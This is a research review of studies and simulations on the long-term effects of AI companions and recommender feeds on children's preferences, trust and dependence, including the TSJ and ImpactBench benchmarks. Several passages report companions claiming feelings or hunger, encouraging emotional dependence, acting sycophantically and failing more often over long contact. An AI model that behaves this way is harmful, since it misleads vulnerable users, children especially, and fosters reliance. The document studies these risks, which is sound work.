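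*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) reports a one-year follow-up of a 2024 trial. Researchers had asked 89 adults to use an AI for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while another 60 used technology as usual. The first group became more attached to the AI during the trial. A year later, 114 of the 149 came back, and the two groups no longer differed significantly in loneliness, dependence, attitudes to AI or several other outcomes. The follow-up was too small to rule out a lasting effect, because it could reliably detect only differences above about half a standard deviation, and the largest difference it found was 0.43.

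The same people also reported their motives for using AI, such as learning, having fun, feeling less lonely or escaping their problems. These motives were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.75 over the year. People with stronger motives of any kind later reported more problematic use, such as losing control over their time. How often they used AI explained only a small part of this link. Using it to manage their feelings and difficulties explained much more, but the follow-up survey asked about this kind of use and problematic use at the same time, so either could have led to the other.

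| Study | What researchers assigned at random | Nearest measure to a preference | What the design can show about cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folk and Dunn | Nothing | How often people used chatbots socially | Which change tended to come first |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing | What people used Character.AI for | Which early habits predict later ones |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and type of conversation | Emotional dependence on the chatbot | Effects of these features, but not of having a chatbot |
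| Guingrich and Graziano | A companion or word games | Desire for social connection | A large effect of three weeks with a companion |
| *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* | How strongly the AI sought a relationship | Intention to seek AI companionship | The effect of that style over four weeks |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | How sycophantic the AI was | Whom people would ask for advice | The effect of sycophancy over three weeks |
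| Suh and colleagues | Five weeks of social and emotional use, or usual use | Reasons for using AI | A large effect that lasts a year |

These measures all concern the AI itself or the user's relationships, so none would have shown whether a companion had persuaded someone to give up painting or train as a nurse.

*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) reviewed 22 empirical studies of attachment to, reliance on and dependence on conversational AI. None provided strong causal evidence. Yan was the only person who assessed the studies. The review left out preprints, so it misses some recent trials.

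### Studies of children and teenagers

Children may start to consult AI about other people long before they have an AI companion. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes a 2026 experiment by Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and colleagues at Uppsala University in Sweden. The 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds in the experiment each chatted with ChatGPT for about five minutes. Then, for each of 21 questions, they chose whether to call a parent waiting in a nearby room or ask ChatGPT, which answered aloud. Seven questions were about facts, such as the distance to the moon, seven were about the child's own life, such as her first word, and seven were about other people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot without speaking.

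The researchers scored each type of question from −7 (children always chose the parent) to +7 (children always chose ChatGPT). Converting the average scores into percentages gives the share of questions for which children chose ChatGPT.

| Type of question | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 66% | 65% |
| Other people | 70% | 70% |
| The child's own life | 31% | 20% |

The children treated questions about other people much like questions about facts. Most (82%) said ChatGPT could make mistakes. The eight-year-olds were the most likely to say so (94%), yet only one of them said that parents knew more than the AI. One child said, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me."

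The experiment measured whom children preferred to ask, not whether they believed or remembered the answers. Novelty may have made ChatGPT more attractive, and the children had more time to get used to it than to talking to a parent by phone. The researchers didn't ask the children why they chose as they did, and some may have wanted to hear what ChatGPT would say about a silent classmate.

Older children may also be drawn to a chatbot that sounds like a close friend. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, and one parent of each, two short conversations about a student whose group had ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot used warm, personal language and promised to always be there. In the other, it was supportive but pointed out that AI has no feelings. The adolescents more often preferred the first chatbot, while parents were more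 likely than their children to prefer the second.

| Adolescents' average rating, from 1 to 5 | Warm chatbot | Chatbot that said AI has no feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeability | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |

Kim, Xie and Yang conclude that adolescents found the two chatbots similarly helpful, although their ratings differed more on helpfulness than on trust. Those who preferred the warm chatbot had worse relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the other or liked both. They may have been looking for support they lacked elsewhere. But the adolescents read someone else's conversation once, so the study can't show whether they would come to rely on such a chatbot, or whether relying on it would change what they want.

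Neither study measured the same child twice. The Uppsala team also tested the two age groups at different times, so the small differences between six- and eight-year-olds may not come from age. Researchers could get repeated measurements by adding questions about companions to an existing cohort study. For example, the official evaluation of Australia's under-16 rule could ask participants whom they consult and what they hope to become, then compare those who start using a companion with those who don't.

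### Comparing trials, surveys and logs

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of studying people's use of AI over time. Trials can isolate the effect of one feature, but they usually last only weeks, and people may talk differently when they know researchers are recording them. Field studies use diaries or logs of ordinary conversations to capture what people do when nobody gives them a task, but they can't establish cause without further assumptions. Surveys can accompany either design.

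| Method | What it could add to a study of children | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Whether one version of a companion changes a child's interests more than another | Effects that take years |
| Repeated survey | Changes in hobbies, friends and ambitions away from the screen | What the companion said |
| Conversation log | Whether the child or the companion first brought up a career | Conversations with parents and friends |

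Logs also record timing. Mitchell and colleagues point out that ten references to depressive thoughts in one conversation may reflect curiosity, whereas ten spread over ten weeks may signal growing risk. Similarly, a boy who asks about becoming a pilot ten times in one evening may have just seen a film, but if he asks every week for a year, he probably wants to be one.

Software could score the conversations for interests or values without asking the child anything. Mitchell and colleagues warn that these scores need careful validation, and that people don't necessarily mention everything they feel. A girl may stop talking to her companion about drawing because she has lost interest, or because she has joined an art club and talks about it there.

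HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study that compared Reddit posts by users of the companion app Replika with posts by similar people over time. The Replika users wrote more about relationships, but their posts also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but a recent bereavement, or something else they never posted about, could have led people both to use Replika and to write darker posts. Public posts are easier to obtain than private logs, but relying on them leaves out anyone who doesn't post.

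Companies hold most of the better records, which is why Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, calls for closer partnerships between companies and academic researchers. Linthicum also describes the net effect of companions on people as an open question. A strong study would combine all three methods by randomly assigning children to different versions of a companion, surveying them every year and, with permission, using the logs to find out what happened between surveys.

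### What a study of children should measure

A study that asks children only about loneliness could miss large changes in how they form their views. Studies should also record whom children consult on each subject. In the Uppsala experiment, the eight-year-olds chose ChatGPT for 70% of questions about other people but only 20% of those about themselves. Across all 21 questions, they chose it 52% of the time, so they would seem to have no preference if only the overall average were reported.

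Researchers could repeat the Uppsala task every year with a friend as a third option. This would show whether a child still prefers the AI once the novelty has worn off, and whether it is replacing her parents or her friends. A child who picks ChatGPT in a laboratory may still go to her brother when she is upset, so researchers could also ask what she did at home, for example whom she told first the last time she fell out with someone.

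It is harder to measure whose opinions a child repeats. Suppose a girl agrees with her companion on 14 of 20 questions about school, hobbies and jobs. That is weak evidence of influence if girls her age who have never used the companion would agree with it on 13. Even if she agreed with it far more often than they did, the reason could be that the companion goes along with her opinions. The chat log can show who expressed an opinion first, but if she heard it from a friend and then repeated it to the companion, she will look like its source.

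A small experiment within the study could avoid this problem. The companion could recommend one of two equally good children's books, chosen at random for each child. A month later, a researcher who doesn't know which book it recommended would let the child choose between them. If the recommendation had no influence, about half of the children would choose the recommended book. Researchers would need about 780 children to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55%. To see whether the companion has more influence than a friend, they could have each child in another group get a recommendation from a friend instead. Using harmless books makes the experiment easier to justify, but researchers may learn little from it about influence on bigger decisions.

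Finally, researchers should check whether an interest lasts without the companion. Suppose two groups of children write stories with a companion five evenings a week. One group then goes four weeks without it and writes one evening a week, while the other keeps it and writes four evenings a week. The three-evening difference suggests that much of the activity depended on the companion. The children may have enjoyed its company or praise more than writing, or needed its help to write. If the first group had also written four evenings a week, the interest would look more like a lasting preference, even if the companion had started it.

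Adults in the AI deactivation study knew when they would get their chatbots back, and children who knew this could put off writing until the break ended. Researchers should therefore ask about their interest in writing again months later, and offer them other ways to pursue it, such as a writing club. A break could also distress a child who relies on her companion. Research cited by Suh and colleagues found such distress when companions that people already used were disrupted. It would be kinder to start with breaks that happen anyway, such as a school camp without phones, although camp also brings new friends and interests.

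## Simulating years of use

Researchers can simulate years of use in hours, and they can take a companion away from a simulated child without upsetting a real one. They can also give the same simulated child two different feeds and compare the results, which would supply a counterfactual baseline. A simulated user can develop new tastes as she watches, unlike a sock-puppet account, whose tastes never change.

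Simulations of recommenders usually use equations to model what a user picks and how her tastes change afterwards. In simulations of AI companions, a language model writes the child's messages. Either way, the results depend on the assumptions researchers have to make about how children react.

### Rules for changing tastes

Carroll and colleagues' method learns how preferences change from records of people's choices. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, started instead from three effects that psychologists have studied in experiments, and wrote an equation for each. Their equation for the mere-exposure effect is

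new preference = old preference + γ × (item − old preference)

where γ, a number from 0 to 1, is how far each item pulls the user's preferences towards itself. Suppose a girl's weights are 0.6 for drawing and 0.4 for football, γ is 0.1, and she watches a football clip, which counts as 0 for drawing and 1 for football. Her new weight for drawing is

0.6 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.6) = 0.54

and her weight for football rises to 0.46. After ten football clips in a row, her weight for drawing is 0.6 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.21. Under this rule, she moves towards whatever the feed shows her, even if she doesn't enjoy it.

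The speed at which her preferences change depends on γ. Her weight for drawing halves after about seven clips if γ is 0.1, and after about 700 if it is 0.001. Psychology research hasn't established the right value for a child's feed. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, each extra viewing of a made-up product raised its rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 if the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

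In the second rule, operant conditioning, the girl's tastes move towards items that turn out better than she expected and away from those that turn out worse. In the third, hedonic adaptation, they drift back to a fixed baseline whatever she watches. If she gives up the feed, her tastes stay where it left them under mere exposure alone, but return to the baseline under hedonic adaptation. A study that takes the feed away for long enough could help to tell these two rules apart.

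Simulating a rule can also expose its flaws. Under the operant conditioning rule, simulated users' interest in a topic went through cycles. It grew until their expectations caught up, then a small disappointment made it collapse. Curmei and colleagues found no sign of such cycles in the psychological research, so the equation may be wrong. They recommend testing each rule on data from a working recommender, but did not do this themselves.

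One of their simulations raises doubts about the common practice of judging feeds by engagement and variety. They built a recommender that offered only items in the direction a user's tastes already seemed to be moving. For users who followed the mere-exposure rule, it achieved higher engagement and more varied viewing, measured by entropy, than a standard recommender, by pushing users from one interest to the next. A platform could therefore truthfully report that a girl's viewing was varied and that she rated it highly, even if its feed kept changing her tastes.

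Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, mathematically modelled a recommender that treats users' tastes as fixed, although they move towards what it recommends. Versions that experimented less and relied more on what they had already learned could polarise users' preferences. The researchers assumed that tastes move this way, so their result can't show that real feeds polarise children. But it suggests that a real experiment should vary how often a feed tries something new.

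### Four years of real listening

Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes*, compared a simulation with young people's actual later listening. They used a public dataset of music listening from October 2011 to September 2016 and selected 1,262 people aged 12 to 25 at the start. They looked only at artists who were new to the listener and whom the listener played at least five times.

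The first six months of data trained the recommender. In each simulated week after that, it offered every user ten artists, a choice model picked some of them, and the recommender retrained on the picks. The choice model treats taste as a kind of memory. A genre's strength for a user is

B = Σ t^(−d)

where t is the number of hours since she listened to an artist of that genre, and the sum runs over all the times she did so. The number d sets how quickly old listening loses its influence. Suppose a girl chose pop three times 100 hours ago and rock once 10 hours ago. If d is 0.3, pop scores 0.75 and rock 0.50, so she will probably choose pop again. If d is 0.8, pop scores 0.08 and rock 0.16, and her latest choice matters more than her usual one.

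The researchers tried six values of d for each user and kept the one that best matched the second six months of real listening. Each value was the best match for at least 10% of users. They then let the simulation run for four more years without correcting it. Every four weeks, they compared the simulated and real mixes of genres. The score was 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so identical mixes score 1. The table shows the results for users who were 13 at the start.

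| | First four weeks | A year later | At age 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of simulated and real listening | 0.684 | 0.578 | 0.497 |
| Share of alternative music, simulated | 21.1% | 23.8% | 21.6% |
| Share of alternative music, real | 17.1% | 15.7% | 12.9% |
| New artists in four weeks, simulated | 18.7 | 18.8 | 8.9 |
| New artists in four weeks, real | 13.9 | 7.8 | 6.8 |

The simulated teenagers kept their taste for alternative music while the real ones were losing theirs. Some of the fall in similarity may instead come from the small number of artists. By 17, the real listeners found only about seven new artists in four weeks, and a mix of genres based on seven artists varies more by chance than one based on fourteen.

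Among the real listeners, the youngest moved furthest from their early tastes. The simulation mostly failed to reproduce this pattern, and age had no overall effect on how far simulated users moved. But the simulation's match with real listening worsened at every age, about as much for adults as for children, so the study doesn't show that such simulations fail only for children. The study also included only 23 people aged 12 and 42 aged 13.

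A forecast that nobody's tastes would change might have matched real listening better than the simulation did. People's later listening had an average similarity of 0.632 to their own first six months of listening, across all ages and years. With the better of two recommendation algorithms, the simulation's similarity to real listening averaged 0.625 during the fitting period and then fell. This comparison slightly favors the no-change forecast, because people's early profiles covered 177 artists on average and so contained less noise. Even so, the simulation is of little use for studying how tastes change if it can't clearly beat that forecast.

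Ungruh and colleagues point out that their simulated users could choose only from the recommender's list. Real teenagers also hear music from friends and follow trends.

### A month with a simulated child

AI companions need a different kind of simulation, because a list of genres can't generate a child's half of the conversation. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) built TSJ (Theater-Stage-Judge), a system in which language models play users in four age groups (3–6, 7–13, 14–18 and 19–29). They defined six risks for each group, such as treating the companion as an authority or depending on it emotionally. For each of the 24 risks, they wrote three characters, with high, moderate and low psychological vulnerability. They tested six models as companions with every character, which took 432 runs of 30 simulated days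 each, or 12,960 days in total.

Every simulated day follows the same steps. The software stores each part of the child's state of mind, such as her separation anxiety, as a number from 0 to 1. A language model turns these numbers into an inner monologue. Another model, the actor, uses the monologue, the day's scene and the three most relevant memories of earlier days to write the child's messages. The companion replies as a product for her age group, such as a homework helper called Tutor Book. After at most seven turns, a "director" program reads the conversation, raises or lowers each number by up to 0.2, and chooses the next scene from three options, partly at random.

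A separate model, GPT-4.1, then scores the companion's behaviour that day from 0 to 4, with higher scores for safer behaviour. For example, when a small child offers it a hamburger, the companion scores 1 if it says it was hungry and 3 if it kindly explains that it runs on electricity. After a score of 0 or 1, GPT-4.1 looks for earlier replies that led to the problem and takes a point off those days' scores too.

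The companions scored lowest on risks of misplaced trust (2.64 on average) and emotional dependence (2.78), and better on physical and other behavioural dangers (over 3.1). In the test of intimacy with adolescents, all six companions scored lower with the moderately vulnerable character than with the other two. Open distress may trigger safeguards that a gradual approach doesn't.

The differences between age groups are harder to interpret. Average scores were lowest for users aged 19 to 29 (2.64) and 3 to 6 (2.91), and about 3.17 for the two groups in between. But GPT-4o played the users in both low-scoring groups, while two other models played the rest. The companion's product role also changed with age, so age, the actor model or the product role could have affected the scores.

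### Does risk settle after 140 turns?

Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests underestimate risk and that estimates become stable only after 140 turns, or 20 days of seven turns each. They base this on the share of runs in which the companion's average score so far was at least as high as its score on day one. This share fell during the month, but only 1.39 percentage points of the fall came after day 20.

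This share would fall even if the companions behaved no worse over time. It starts at 100%, because on day one the average and the first score are the same. Suppose a companion scores 3 or 4 each day at random and never changes. The average soon drops below 4 in runs that begin with a 4, but it can't drop below 3 in runs that begin with a 3, so the share falls to about 50%. In TSJ, it ended between 37.5% and 55.6%, depending on the model. Some companions may well have deteriorated, but comparing average scores in the first and last ten days would be a better way to find out.

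The claim that risk settles by day 20 also applies only to that month. The researchers measured how much decline remained before day 30, so they can't tell whether a new problem would appear in the third month or the second year. A longer run would be easy to add, and we would learn more about childhood from it than from a finer analysis of 30 days.

### Checking the simulated child

TSJ's judge passed a reasonable test. Three experts scored 100 conversations without seeing the judge's scores, and its agreement with their consensus was 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The simulated children were checked less rigorously. Experts screened several models for each age group and chose those whose language and behaviour seemed right for the age. The paper reports no comparison with real children, and there is no evidence that a real child's feelings would change as the director decided.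 Separation anxiety could change by up to 0.2 a day, so a simulated child could go from none to the maximum in five days.

Such light checks are common. *"Hot-Blooded" vs "Cold-Blooded"* (2026) describes validation in this field as underdeveloped, with many studies relying on surface impressions. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) checks its simulated children more thoroughly than most, using linguistic criteria as well as expert opinion and testing whether the children stay consistent when a scenario is repeated or altered.

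Simulated pupils have matched real ones poorly. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), real fifth-graders answered 68.7% of questions correctly, while six models told to play fifth-graders got between 95.6% and 98.5%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the pupils and the models was at least 0.634, compared with 0.006 between the pupils and a second group of real pupils. A simulated ten-year-old who knows too much may question claims that a real one would believe. In interviews described in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), teachers who had tutored simulated students said the students' language was too complex and their emotional reactions were lacking.

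It is easier to ask adults whether a simulated child sounds right. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), annotators rated 100 questions from a model playing a child aged 7 to 11 and judged 70% clearly child-like, 26% slightly off and 4% not child-like. But two studies of simulated conversations, designed with adults in mind, show that sounding right is a weak test.

In *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) had one model write both sides of 2,240 conversations of four, six or eight messages. In each, the chatbot displayed one of 16 behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings. Adults rated these chatbots as more natural than those in 70 real conversations. The gap came from the real conversations with the companion app Replika, which people found less natural than the simulated ones. People rated only the chatbots, so the ratings are little evidence of whether the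 simulated users were realistic.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with users' messages. Models rewrote some of the messages people had sent to ChatGPT to make bad replies more likely. When seven annotators saw pairs of real and rewritten messages, they identified the real one only 29% of the time, which is worse than guessing. If model-written messages can seem more real than real ones, researchers need to compare what simulated and real children say and do.

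### Short tests and long ones

CompanionSim is mainly used to measure how people perceive a chatbot's behaviour. Adults in the United States, and later in four countries, liked the chatbots slightly less when they acted like companions. In Kim, Xie and Yang's study, American adolescents read two conversations and more often preferred the warmer chatbot. The studies used different conversations and questions, but adults' reactions are clearly a risky substitute for teenagers'.

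*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested far more behaviours than TSJ, but in much shorter conversations. It defined 809 good or bad behaviours and used three situations for each, with a teenage and an adult version. For each version, a model played the user in a conversation of up to six turns with each of ten target models, for 48,540 conversations in total. At planned points, the simulated user applied pressure, for example by demanding a direct answer. The target models showed the good behaviours in 68.7% of tests and avoided the bad ones in 53.1%.

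With teenagers, the models were 26.7 percentage points less likely than with adults to offer small steps to try alone, and 10 points more likely to claim to have thoughts or feelings about the user. Each figure comes from only 30 conversations per age group, so the second gap amounts to three conversations. Across all the harmful behaviours, the models did slightly better with teenagers.

| | TSJ | ImpactBench | CompanionSim |
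|---|---|---|---|
| Length of contact | 30 simulated days, up to 7 turns each | One conversation of up to 6 turns | One conversation of 4, 6 or 8 messages |
| Simulated users | Aged 3 to 29, with changing states of mind | Teenagers and adults | General chatbot users |
| What researchers measured | Safety of the companion's replies | Whether a good or bad behaviour occurred | How adults perceived the chatbot |
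| Check on the simulated user | Experts screened the actor models | Experts rated 81% of 86 conversations somewhat or very realistic | No direct comparison with real users |

Huang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by starting from real messages. In 229 conversations of two to five turns, models broke the researchers' rules more often than in opening replies, which supports TSJ's emphasis on longer contact. But researchers can't use recorded messages to continue a new conversation for 30 days, because the user wrote each one in response to a different chatbot.

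### Real replies, assumed reactions

In TSJ and ImpactBench, the companion's replies are real outputs of models that people can use. A companion that tells a simulated six-year-old it is hungry could tell a real one the same thing. Simulation can therefore show how a model behaves over long periods of contact, as long as the simulated child writes roughly what a real child might. Developers can use it to find and fix bad replies before any child sees them, but not to measure how common those replies are. ImpactBench's experts judged that the simulated user put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71% of the conversations they reviewed, so the failure rates don't describe ordinary use.

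The child's reactions have no such grounding. If a simulated girl grows dependent on a companion over 30 days, researchers learn only what the software's rules and a language model predict for such a girl. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models don't react as people do when a small change in wording alters the meaning. This matters for companions because an update to one may change its tone only slightly. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that even their multi-turn tests cannot represent dependence or changes in belief.

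Uncertain predictions can still help researchers decide what to test on people. Suppose a company is considering 20 versions of a feed and can afford a long trial of only two. It could simulate all 20 under each of Curmei and colleagues' rules, with both fast and slow changes of taste. If one version shifts users' tastes more than the others under nearly every assumption, the company has good reason to include it in the trial. If that happens only when γ is 0.1, the reason to include it is much weaker.

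### A test against held-out years

To test whether a simulation can predict how children change, researchers need years of real data that they did not use to build it. Suppose a panel study follows children from age 9 to 15, collecting yearly questionnaires and donated viewing records. Researchers could fit the simulation to the data from ages 9 to 11, publish its settings, and run it to age 15 before looking at the later answers.

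Researchers should compare the simulation's errors with those of two simple forecasts. One assumes that each child stays the same, and the other adds the average change that other children show between those ages. Suppose the simulation's predictions of a child's interest in science are typically off by 16 points out of 100, while the no-change forecast is off by 19 and the average-change forecast by 15. The simulation is then less accurate than simply adding the average change. No forecast could be perfect, because the children's answers contain random error.

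A simulation can correctly predict how children will grow up with a feed and still be wrong about the feed's effect on them. Checking the predicted effect requires that some of the children had a different feed, ideally by random assignment, as in a holdout group. Suppose the simulation predicts an average interest in science of 45 with the new feed and 53 with the old one, and the real averages are 45 and 49. The prediction for children with the new feed is exactly right, but the simulation predicts that the new feed lowers interest by 8 points, twice the real effect of 4.

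Simulated companion users need a similar test. With permission, researchers could use a child's first months of conversations to set up a simulated version of her, then compare what the two ask about, whom they consult and when they lose interest over the following years. TSJ's children came back every day for a month, while the British children who used ChatGPT spent about an hour on it over 28 days. The company would have to keep the old companion running, or the simulated child would be talking to a different one.

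Short experiments offer a quicker first check. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists a study that simulated 70 survey experiments to see whether language models could predict the results. Researchers could do the same with experiments on children, such as the one in which six- and eight-year-olds chose between a parent and ChatGPT. They would need unpublished results, since published ones may be in the model's training data. They would also need to test each outcome separately, because a simulation that correctly predicts what music a teenager likes could still be wrong about what job she wants.
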